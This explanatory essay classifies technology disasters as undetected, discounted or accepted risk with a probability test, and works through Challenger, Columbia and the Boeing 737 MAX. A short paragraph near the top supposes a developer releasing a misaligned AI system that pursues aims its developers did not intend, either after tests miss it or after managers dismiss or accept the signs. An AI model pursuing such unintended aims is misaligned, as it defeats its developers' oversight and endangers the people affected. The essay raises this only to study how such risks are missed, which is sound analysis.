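# Technology disasters sorted by undetected, discounted and accepted risk

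## How a disaster is sorted by what was known beforehand

One way to classify technology disasters is by what the people in charge knew beforehand. A hazard is a property of a product or system that can cause serious harm. Some disasters come from a hazard that nobody had seen. In others, somebody saw the hazard and raised it, but the people with the authority to stop the work explained the warning away. In still others, those people believed the danger was real and went ahead anyway because of money, a deadline, or a benefit they thought worth the risk.

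These cases seem to call for different remedies. More testing is the obvious answer to a hazard nobody has detected, but it does little good when managers already have the test results and discount them. An outside reviewer, or a rule that lets an engineer halt a launch, might do more in that case. Managers who understand the danger and accept it already have the information they need. If anything changes their minds, it will probably be the prospect of a lawsuit, a fine or a regulator's refusal.

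A company could also release a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, in any of these ways. Its tests might miss the misalignment, its managers might explain away the signs, or they might believe the system is dangerous and release it anyway. Knowing which is most likely would help decide whether to work first on detecting misalignment, on getting people to act on test results, or on changing what developers stand to gain and lose.

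### A test for release decisions

The classes apply to release decisions, which are decisions to launch, sell, deploy or keep operating a system. A product usually goes through many such decisions before it hurts anyone, so a single disaster can include all three classes. Each decision is classified by the beliefs of its deciders, the people with the authority to stop or delay the release.

Let *e* be the probability of serious harm that the available evidence supported at the time, *b* the probability that the deciders believed, and *t* the level above which a risk counts as serious. If the deciders proceed, then the risk was

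- undetected when *e* < *t* and *b* < *t*: the evidence did not show a serious chance of the harm, and the deciders did not believe in one;
- discounted when *e* ≥ *t* but *b* < *t*: the evidence showed a serious chance, and the deciders judged it remote, minor or unproven;
- accepted when *b* ≥ *t*: the deciders believed there was a serious chance and went ahead.

The condition for accepted risk does not include *e*, because decision-makers who believe a risk is greater than the evidence supports, and proceed anyway, have still accepted what they consider a serious risk.

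Both *e* and *b* are probabilities in the sense used in Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a guide to risk for the offshore industry. Each is a degree of belief that an event will occur, given some background knowledge, rather than a physical frequency. The guide's example is a large leak on an offshore installation. Statistics from comparable installations might give 2 such leaks per 100 years of operation. This installation has had quite a lot of small leaks but never a large one, and an analyst who considers all this may settle on 5 in 100. An analyst with different assumptions would reach a different figure. *e* is the figure a careful analyst would reach from everything the organisation could have known, and *b* is the deciders' own figure. The two can differ because the deciders had seen less evidence or had interpreted the same evidence more optimistically.

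A low *e* can also be based on very little knowledge. The Association compares a coin toss with a possible terrorist attack. Someone might give each a probability of 50 percent, but the knowledge behind the estimate is strong for the coin and may be very weak for the attack. Similarly, a product that passed years of hard testing and one that hardly anyone tested may both have had a low *e* at launch, and both fall under undetected risk. The value of *t* has to be lower when the harm is worse. A one-in-a-thousand chance of scorching a kitchen worktop is tolerable, but the same chance of bringing down a full airliner is not.

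The classes can follow one another, as in this invented example. A company sells a home battery that stores solar power. The serious harm is a fatal fire in the next twelve months, and *t* is 0.01.

| Decision | Evidence at the time | *e* | *b* | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: launch | 3,000 hours of bench tests without a fire | 0.002 | 0.001 | Undetected |
| September: keep selling | Nine returned units with scorched casings, and an engineer's memo about them | 0.05 | 0.003 | Discounted |
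| December: keep selling | An outside laboratory reproduces the fault | 0.08 | 0.06 | Accepted |

In September the board reads the memo and blames the customers' chargers. By December it no longer believes that, but it does not order a recall because one in the busiest season would bankrupt the firm. In January a battery catches fire and two people die. Newspapers will write that the company knew. It did know by December, but not in March, and whether it knew in September depends on whether reading the memo but blaming the chargers counts as knowing.

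If the board had stopped sales in September, the company would have replaced the faulty cell and nobody would have died. This fourth outcome is a heeded hazard, one that somebody detected and that led to a fix, a delay or a cancellation. Heeded hazards leave no disaster to study, which makes it hard to learn how organisations usually treat warnings. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in a passage reprinted in the retrospective *Barry Turner*, called accident investigations "left censored" because investigators look only at the systems that failed and never at similar ones that did not. Even a hundred disasters with ignored warnings cannot reveal the heed rate, the share of detected hazards that somebody acts on.

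A few hazards that people heeded do become known. The structural engineer William LeMessurier discovered that a New York tower he had engineered might be too weak. His office had considered only winds hitting the building's faces squarely, as the city's building code required, and his new calculations made him doubt that the bolted joints could withstand strong winds from the corners. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he flew to Canada to ask specialists at the University of Western Ontario for a frank assessment, heard that the stress might be even worse than he had calculated, and told the building's architect. Welders reinforced the joints, and the tower is still standing.

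### Turner and the incubation of disasters

The British sociologist Barry Turner developed the first general account of what organisations know before a disaster. His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) drew on 84 official accident reports and mainly argued that disasters are "failures of foresight". Turner described a sequence of stages. People begin with accepted beliefs about hazards and take precautions to match. During what he called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate without anyone taking proper notice. A precipitating event then exposes the gap between belief and reality, and the disaster follows at once. Rescuers improvise, and finally the organisation revises its beliefs.

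*Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) and the retrospective both list four recurring patterns that Turner found in the incubation period. People miss or misread events because their assumptions are wrong. They also miss events because information is hard to handle in a complicated situation. They fail to notice breaches of precautions, often because the rules are out of date or unclear. They are also reluctant to fear the worst, and play down a danger as it emerges.

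The reluctance to fear the worst is discounted risk almost by definition. The other patterns could produce either undetected or discounted risk. Wrong assumptions produce an undetected risk if nothing available contradicted them, but Turner also included the disregard of outsiders' complaints under this heading, and a well-founded complaint is evidence that raises *e*. Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* quotes the sociologist Andrew Hopkins's summary of Turner's answer, which lists five ways warning information fails. Only one of them, information that is "completely unknown", clearly belongs to undetected risk. The others are information that people note without fully appreciating it, that nobody puts together correctly, that never reaches senior managers, or that fits no existing category. In all four, somebody in the organisation had part of the warning. If the parts together supported a serious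 chance of harm, *e* was above *t* while *b* stayed below it.

Accepted risk is nearly absent from the scheme, partly because of how Turner defined a disaster. He restricted the incubation network to chains of events that "are not perceived or are misperceived", and he wrote that an incident caused only by a bad response to a recognised warning was more likely to be an accident, in his terms, than a disaster. His definition would therefore tend to exclude cases in which a company saw the danger plainly and accepted the risk, which qualifies his finding that disasters are failures of foresight. He did see that power matters, and wrote that powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognise and that others may dispute the official version. Diane Vaughan, who built on his work, later coined "normalization of deviance" for the way repeated survival makes a departure from safety norms look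 normal.

### Blind spots, black swans and predictable surprises

Chun Wei Choo, who studies how organisations use information, sorted the failures of the incubation period into three types. In an epistemic blind spot, people do not heed warnings because the information does not fit their beliefs or because they have no frame for recognising it. In risk denial, they register the warning, often in a formal report, but then discount it. In a structural impediment, they recognise the warning, but rules, ranks and divisions of labour keep them from responding effectively.

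Choo's cases suggest that the blind spot is a discounted risk, though it resembles an undetected one. One case is the American intelligence failure before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In July of that year, an FBI agent in Phoenix sent colleagues a memo about a possible coordinated effort by Bin Laden to send students to the United States for civil aviation training. In August, the bureau detained a flight student whom it suspected of involvement in a hijacking plot. Officials generally believed that an attack would come overseas, and they interpreted the reports accordingly. Because the evidence existed but did not change that belief, the risk counts as discounted under the test, provided the scattered reports together showed a serious chance of an attack.

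Risk denial fits the discounted class more directly. An internal audit of Barings Bank's Singapore office in mid-1994 found that one trader, Nick Leeson, ran both the trading desk and the back office that checked it. The auditors recommended separating the roles. The chief executive of the investment bank and several other senior managers saw the report, but nobody had separated the roles by February 1995, when Leeson's unauthorised losses broke the bank. Yet Choo also suggests that managers in denial may think a risk "small or acceptable". Managers who think a serious risk is small have discounted it, but those who think it is large and acceptable have accepted it, and the label "denial" makes this second group hard to identify.

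Choo's clearest structural case is from Children's Hospital in Boston, where a five-year-old boy had a seizure after surgery in 2003. A specialist on the telephone ordered less medication than the standard protocol required. One doctor was alarmed by the doses but did not intervene, and another was surprised but felt that the decision belonged to the specialist. By the time a senior physician arrived, the boy had stopped breathing. Several people at the bedside had doubts, but the specialist making the decision was worried instead that higher doses would spoil a later investigation. Under the test, this risk would also count as discounted if the specialist thought the danger was slight.

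All of Choo's types therefore fall mostly within one class, but they are still worth separating because their remedies differ. He suggests countering blind spots with a wider search for information and alternative ways of framing a problem, denial with open discussion and outside criticism, and structural impediments with deliberate sharing of information across departments. A high count of discounted risks alone would not be enough to choose among these remedies.

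The essayist Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an extreme event that nobody could predict but everybody can explain afterwards. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, redefined the term relative to what a particular person knows. In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, Aven (2015) distinguished three kinds of surprise. Unknown unknowns are events that nobody knows about. Unknown knowns are events that others know about but the people assessing the risk do not. The
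third kind consists of events that the assessors know about but judge so improbable that they do not expect them.

Unknown unknowns are the purest form of undetected risk. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives an example of how such ignorance can look like established knowledge. Until around 1960, engineers believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments seemed to confirm this, but they used too little gas, and later trials showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open. An engineer who relied on the early experiments in 1955 had a low *e* and a low *b*, and could hardly have done otherwise.

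Whether an unknown known counts as a discounted risk depends on how broadly "available" is defined. If a nearby colleague or a standard handbook had the answer, it belongs in *e*, and the risk was discounted. If the knowledge was in a foreign competitor's files, it probably does not belong in *e*. Events judged negligible also fall into two groups. If the evidence pointed to a serious chance of harm and the analysts argued it away, the risk was discounted. If the evidence supported a tiny probability and the event happened anyway, the risk counts as undetected under the test. The word "undetected" is slightly odd here, because people had detected the hazard, though the evidence had not shown a serious chance of harm from it.

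Other risk researchers object to using the term "black swan" this broadly. Haugen and Vinnem (2015) proposed keeping it for unknown unknowns and thought the wider use counterproductive for managing risk. Krausmann and Necci (2021), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, agreed, partly because companies can use the label as an excuse for not having prepared. They also said that dropping a scenario because it seems too improbable is a conscious decision to accept a specific risk. By the *e*, *b*, *t* test, that is true if the people deciding doubted the low probability estimate and used it anyway, but not if they sincerely believed it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which was the case.

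Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who write on management, start from nearly the opposite position to Aven's. They define a predictable surprise as an event that catches an organisation off guard although its leaders already had all the information they needed to anticipate it, so *e* is above *t* by definition. In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), Bazerman, like Choo, uses the attacks of 2001 as an example. He grants that nobody knew, or arguably could have known, that terrorists would fly four airliners at New York and Washington. But he claims that the government had enough information to conclude that airline security had dangerous gaps, which somebody could exploit in various ways. The value of *e* therefore depends on how one describes the harm. It was tiny for that particular plot and much larger for some serious attack through those gaps. The broader description is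 fairer because closing the gaps did not require knowing the plot.

Bazerman attributes inaction partly to overoptimism, self-serving judgements of who is to blame, too little weight on the future, attachment to the status quo and a reluctance to invest against a problem one has never experienced. He also lists organisational and political barriers. Opponents of action on the climate, he writes, first denied that a problem existed, then denied responsibility for it, and finally objected that a remedy would cost too much. Denying that the problem exists is discounting the risk. Opponents who object to the cost have more or less conceded the danger, and so have moved to accepting the risk while still opposing action.

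Watkins and Bazerman's advice to managers follows the same pattern, which West summarises in *Best in Brief* as recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Leaders who fail at recognition do not see the threat, while those who recognise it, rank it as serious and then fail to mobilise have in effect accepted it. Bazerman doubts that the boundary is sharp. In Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), he says the answer to whether people fail to notice or notice and fail to act is "often somewhere in the middle".

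### The legal ladder

Criminal lawyers have had to make these distinctions for much longer, because punishment depends on them. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures, has four levels of culpability. A person acts purposely when they aim to cause the result, and knowingly when they are aware that the result is "practically certain". A person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" acts recklessly. A person acts negligently when they should have been aware of such a risk but were not, and their failure to perceive it is a gross deviation from reasonable care.

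Purpose has no place among the three classes, since deciders in a technology disaster do not want the harm. The other levels of culpability match the classes fairly well. Knowledge and recklessness both correspond to accepted risk because both require a *b* above *t*, with *b* close to 1 for knowledge. Negligence corresponds to discounted risk, where evidence of the risk was available but the deciders did not believe it. The distinction between discounting and accepting a risk is therefore roughly the legal distinction between negligence and recklessness. An undetected risk would normally involve no culpability, unless the law imposes strict liability.

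The *Model Penal Code* also covers people who avoid finding out. It treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists, such as a defect in a product, as knowledge of that fact, unless the person "actually believes that it does not exist". This exception protects someone who sincerely discounted the risk, but not a manager who suspects the defect and avoids the laboratory report. Under the *e*, *b*, *t* test, that manager has also accepted the risk if the suspicion amounts to a *b* above *t*.

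In law, taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable, but the test for the three classes has no such condition. Doctors who give a drug with a 2 percent chance of killing the patient, because the disease kills half of untreated patients, have accepted a serious risk, but no court would call them reckless.

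## Accident inquiries: Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts. Each time, investigators could read much of what the agency and its contractors had written beforehand, from test reports to launch briefings, and they questioned the managers about what they had believed. Few disasters allow such good estimates of *e* and *b*. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, because of damage from its launch sixteen days earlier. In both cases engineers had watched the hazard cause minor damage for years, so neither risk was undetected by the time of the accident. The dispute is whether the managers discounted the danger or accepted it.

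### The booster joint

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol made them as steel cylinders full of fuel, which crews stacked and sealed together at the launch site. At each of these connections, called field joints, the rim of one cylinder slotted into a U-shaped channel on the next. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary that served as a backup, closed the gap between the metal surfaces, and a layer of putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. The pressure of ignition should have driven the putty towards the rings, compressing the air in between, and that air should have squeezed the primary O-ring into the gap.

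The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes a 1977 test in which engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They expected the joint to clamp shut, but it bent open by as much as 0.052 inches. An O-ring therefore had to spring outwards fast enough to fill a widening gap. Thiokol later estimated that the secondary O-ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but that its chances of sealing fell over the next 160 milliseconds and were slight after that.

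Cold rubber springs back slowly. In 1985 Thiokol engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and moved the plates apart at roughly the speed at which a booster joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, told the Rogers Commission that using a cold ring was like trying to push a brick into a crack, while a warm ring was like a sponge. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch. The commission concluded that the seals in a joint of the right booster failed and hot gas escaped.

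### What NASA and Thiokol knew

The earliest warnings came from NASA engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In 1978 a Marshall branch chief signed a memo Ray had drafted, which warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to this memo or to a stronger one written a year later. Thiokol's engineers did not believe the joint's movement would cause significant problems. By 1986 the positions had nearly reversed, and Thiokol's engineers were alarmed while Marshall's managers gave reassurances.

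Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight on the second shuttle mission, in November 1981, when it eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody reported the damage at the top-level review before the next flight.

NASA graded components by the consequences of their failure. In the definitions the Rogers Commission reproduced, "criticality 1" meant that a failure would cause the loss of lives or the vehicle, and "1R" meant the same for a part with a backup. The joint was graded 1R until December 1982, when Marshall's managers finally accepted that the secondary ring was not a dependable backup once the joint had opened, and regraded it to 1. NASA's rules required such systems to survive a single failure, so the shuttle now needed a waiver to fly. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed one in March 1983, days before the next launch. He told investigators that the boosters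 had seemed "probably one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. Glynn Lunney, who had handled the waiver one level down, said he had expected both seals to work unless the parts fit together unusually badly. NASA had conceded by regrading the joint that one failed ring could kill a crew, but the managers who approved the waiver still trusted the second ring as a backup.

Damage became more common in 1984, partly because of a safety check. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped in air to test the O-rings for leaks. The air blew small holes in the putty, and at ignition each hole could direct a jet of hot gas at a ring. Higher test pressure made this worse. In the similar joints at the boosters' nozzles, the share of flights with O-ring damage or leaks rose from 12 percent to 56 percent when NASA raised the pressure from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, and to 88 percent at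 200. Thiokol and NASA knew that the check made holes, but they kept the higher pressure because at a lower one the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing at all.

They justified further flights with Thiokol's calculation that erosion could be at most 90 thousandths of an inch deep. In the laboratory, a ring with 95 thousandths missing had still held pressure. The physicist Richard Feynman attacked this sort of reasoning in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the inquiry's report. Before Challenger's last flight, officials had claimed "a safety factor of three" because the erosion on an earlier flight was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail. Feynman replied that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, because the beam was never supposed to crack. He also pointed out that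 the erosion model was a curve fitted to data, and that some of the data points were twice as high as the curve.

In April 1985 a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and gas burned away 171 thousandths of an inch of it, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring also eroded, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded with a launch constraint, which meant that the problem had to be resolved or explained before each flight, but he then waived it six times in a row.

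Boisjoly thought this failure had destroyed the argument for flying. In a memo of 31 July 1985 to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, he wrote that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that if it failed the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a dedicated team. Thiokol formed one in August, but in October another Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that people were delaying the team in every way they could. In August, Thiokol and Marshall had also shown NASA headquarters the whole history of damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission thought this history alone should have led NASA to act before another launch. By then *e* was probably above any sensible *t*, even without considering the cold.

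On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F and soot had got past the primary rings in two field joints. In a conference call that evening between Thiokol's engineers and Marshall's managers, Lund presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F. According to testimony before the Rogers Commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule, and that it might ground the shuttle until April.

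Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch. Soon after the call ended, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. Mulloy warned him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of bad weather at sea, but did not mention the O-rings. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the most senior official in the launch chain, knew that Thiokol had objected.

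### The flights missing from the chart

Boisjoly could not put a number on the danger. When he cited the damage at 53°F, somebody on the call replied that soot had also got past a ring after a launch at 75°F. The managers were comparing only the flights on which O-rings had suffered damage. For the field joints there were seven of these, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and those numbers show no obvious pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights go in as well, as in this count by the Rogers Commission:

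| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

Damage was more common on cold flights than warm ones even among the 15 flights at the higher leak-check pressure, which NASA introduced early in 1984. The comparison is limited to these flights because they include all four cold ones, and the higher pressure could otherwise explain the difference. The table of flights in the inquiry's report shows damage on all 4 cold flights and 2 of the 11 warm ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the six damaged flights including all four cold ones would have been about 1 percent.

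Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, went further and estimated the probability of disaster. They used the 23 earlier launches from which NASA had recovered the boosters. Their main tool was logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β*T*

where *p* is the probability of O-ring damage, *T* is the joint temperature, and the data determine α and β. A negative β means that damage becomes likelier as the joint gets colder. They then estimated how often damage would lead to the complete failure of a field joint. At 31°F the probability of a catastrophe came out at 13 percent or more. At 60°F it was still about 2 percent, so waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the risk but left a serious one.

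The 13 percent figure is uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch, and the curve might have a different shape at that temperature. The statisticians also knew from the accident which variable mattered. But the data and the method both existed in January 1986, so 0.13 is a fair value for *e*.

The closest thing to a figure for *b* comes from Feynman, who found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. With *e* at 0.13 and *b* at 0.00001, the launch counts as discounted for any threshold *t* between the two.

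But these management figures are for an ordinary flight, and nobody at Marshall wrote down a probability of failure for a frozen joint. Feynman also left open whether managers believed their numbers or produced them for outsiders. The testimony is more direct evidence of what they believed, and most of it suggests a low *b*. Mulloy thought the primary ring would seal, partly because two laboratory tests at 30°F had gone well. Moore and Aldrich had heard nothing to worry them. The risk still counts as discounted in their case because *e* includes what the organisation knew, even if nobody had told the people at the top.

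### Foam and "accepted risk"

The shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen at −423°F. Without insulation, thick ice would have formed on it and could have fallen off and hit the orbiter, so NASA covered the tank in foam, but pieces of foam also fell off. The original specification prohibited debris from the tank and required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds. A pound of foam moving at 400 miles per hour carries about 5,300 foot-pounds. Orbiters survived many impacts above the limit, so the heat shield could withstand more than the specification required, but nobody had designed it for foam strikes.

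The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found debris damage on every shuttle flight and photographs of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available imagery. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. Engineers treated the foam loss as dangerous at first, but after enough safe landings, managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem of replacing tiles between flights. In 1986 Aldrich cited the programme's handling of foam to the Challenger inquiry as an example of good risk management.

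Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge shaped by hand where struts joined the tank to the orbiter. NASA first saw this ramp lose foam in 1983. It repaired the orbiter's tiles and declared the problem closed without documenting that it had fixed the cause. After a piece about 26 inches long came off in 1992, one NASA office labelled the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the office responsible for the tank wrote that the loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue".

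NASA defined an accepted risk as a threat that was "known and understood", could not be completely eliminated, and came from circumstances "considered unlikely to reoccur". Managers who applied the label were therefore recording a belief that the danger was small enough to tolerate, not a decision to fly despite a serious one, so *b* was below *t* and the risk was discounted. Foam loss did not meet NASA's definition, because foam came off on most flights and NASA had not established why. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that safety staff "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support".

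In October 2002, during Atlantis's flight STS-112, the ramp shed a piece about a foot long. It hit a ring near the base of one booster and left a dent three inches deep. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve it or show that it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had given every earlier bipod loss they knew of this classification. This time they refused, and asked the tank project to find the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. They later moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight.

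Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. Just under 82 seconds later, a piece 21 to 27 inches long came loose from the same ramp and struck the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a NASA case study (2011). The impact broke open the heat shield along the wing's front edge, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified this breach as the physical cause of the loss.

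Photo analysts confirmed the foam strike and sent film of it around NASA while the crew were in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures of the wing in space, none of which led to a picture, and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. According to the board, managers gave the engineers' worries less weight than their own belief that foam could not hurt the orbiter and the need to keep to the schedule. Managers also assumed that nobody could have saved the crew even if pictures had shown a hole, although the investigators thought a repair or rescue might have been possible.

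That assumption makes the case harder to classify. A manager who thought foam was harmless had discounted the risk, but one who feared the wing was damaged and saw no point in looking would be more like the manager in the earlier legal example, who suspects a defect and avoids the laboratory report.

Columbia's *e* is harder to estimate than Challenger's. The ramp had shed foam on 6 of the 71 earlier flights with good enough pictures, or about 8 percent, though NASA had noticed only four of these losses at the time. None had killed anyone, but 111 flights without a fatal strike are compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a risk of nearly 3 percent per flight. The safe landings therefore could not show that *e* was below 1 in 100, and there were reasons to put it higher, because the foam loss was unexplained and foam had recently struck STS-112. The case for discounted risk is good but arguable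 at launch, and much stronger after the strike, when NASA knew that a large piece had hit the wing and could have tried to find out what damage it had done.

### Normalization or a gamble

Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by studying Challenger. On her account, the managers mostly followed the rules. When a joint behaved unexpectedly, engineers and managers analysed the damage, found a reason to tolerate it, recorded the reason and flew. After the flight succeeded, they came to expect that damage, so they judged slightly worse damage on the next flight against a lower standard. Vaughan was arguing against the view that managers were "amoral calculators" who understood the danger, weighed it against the schedule and the contract, and decided to gamble. Normalization produces discounted risk, because *b* stays low while *e* rises, whereas a calculated gamble is accepted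 risk.

Much of the record fits Vaughan's account. Managers tolerated deeper erosion as they gained experience, and they defended each step openly in flight reviews, which suggests that they were not hiding a gamble. Even Boisjoly said that he had been comfortable with flying as long as conditions stayed within the range of earlier flights. Feynman compared relying on past success to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next, and he thought that officials had "fooled themselves". There is also little sign that managers literally calculated the risk. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis and quotes its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything".

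Other parts look more like a gamble. Two NASA officials told investigators that the agency had approved the 1983 waiver so that the next shuttle could fly, though Weeks denied it. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the file on O-ring erosion while its engineers were still looking for a solution. When investigators asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." An 18-page analysis of the cold launch in January 1985 was reduced to a single chart for the top-level review, and the chart left out temperature. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation "in order to accommodate a major customer". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's goal of finishing a section of the International Space Station on time encouraged managers to keep flying after the October strike.

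Most of this second group of facts shows that managers had a motive to fly, but not that they believed flying was dangerous. Someone under pressure may sincerely believe a weak argument for safety, and then the pressure has lowered *b* and the risk is still discounted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed both accidents on past definitions of risk combined with problems in NASA's organisation. That explanation allows for pressure without requiring that managers knowingly accepted the danger. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, reports that the Challenger inquiry concluded managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The test puts these two possibilities in different classes, since only managers who had known could have accepted the risk.

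Lund is the person most likely to have known the risk. He presented the recommendation against launching, and later that evening he joined the managers who reversed it. They had no new measurements, although somebody had pointed out during the break that a ring could lose 125 thousandths of an inch and still seal. Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night it had ended up trying to prove that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Someone who can't prove that a motor will fail may still think it has a one-in-ten chance of failing. Lund accepted the risk if he thought something like that when he changed his recommendation, but discounted it if the talk of margins had persuaded him. His testimony is compatible with both.

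## Accident inquiries: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

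Engineers could examine years of minor damage involving the shuttle's O-rings and foam. The warnings about MCAS, by contrast, came from a simulator session, a test flight and some emails, and few people knew about all of them. Boeing also made the software more powerful late in its development. The same hazard therefore belongs to different classes at different decisions, and at one decision its class depends on who was deciding.

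Most of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report harshly criticizes Boeing and the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it quotes emails and test records at length, so readers can judge these separately from its conclusions.

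### What MCAS did

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing one. The 737 sits low, with only 17 inches between the old engines and the ground, so Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher.

This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too high, the wing stalls and the aircraft starts to fall. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle tended to raise the nose even more. In one tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column go slack when its resistance should have changed smoothly. Boeing tried small vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then wrote MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which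 tilted the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), its purpose was to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

The first version of MCAS activated only when speed, angle of attack and G-force were all high, and it could tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing allowed MCAS to activate at those speeds and to tilt the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

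Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. These sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. The House committee cites Bloomberg's count of at least 140 damaged sensors on American aircraft since the early 1990s. If the sensor in use wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would lower the nose of an aircraft flying normally, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. A version that compared both sensors could have shut itself off when they disagreed.

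Boeing had already built a version of MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick. To stop MCAS on the MAX, pilots had to recognise the problem and flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer controls. The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft.

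### The ten-second test

Aircraft makers rate each possible malfunction by how bad its consequences would be, and a worse rating requires more backup. Under FAA guidance, the failure of one component should never cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as too mild to require a second sensor. That rating depended on how quickly pilots reacted, because a slow response could make an otherwise harmless malfunction fatal. Federal regulators assume in their guidelines that pilots will respond within four seconds, and Boeing's documents gave the typical reaction time as about four seconds.

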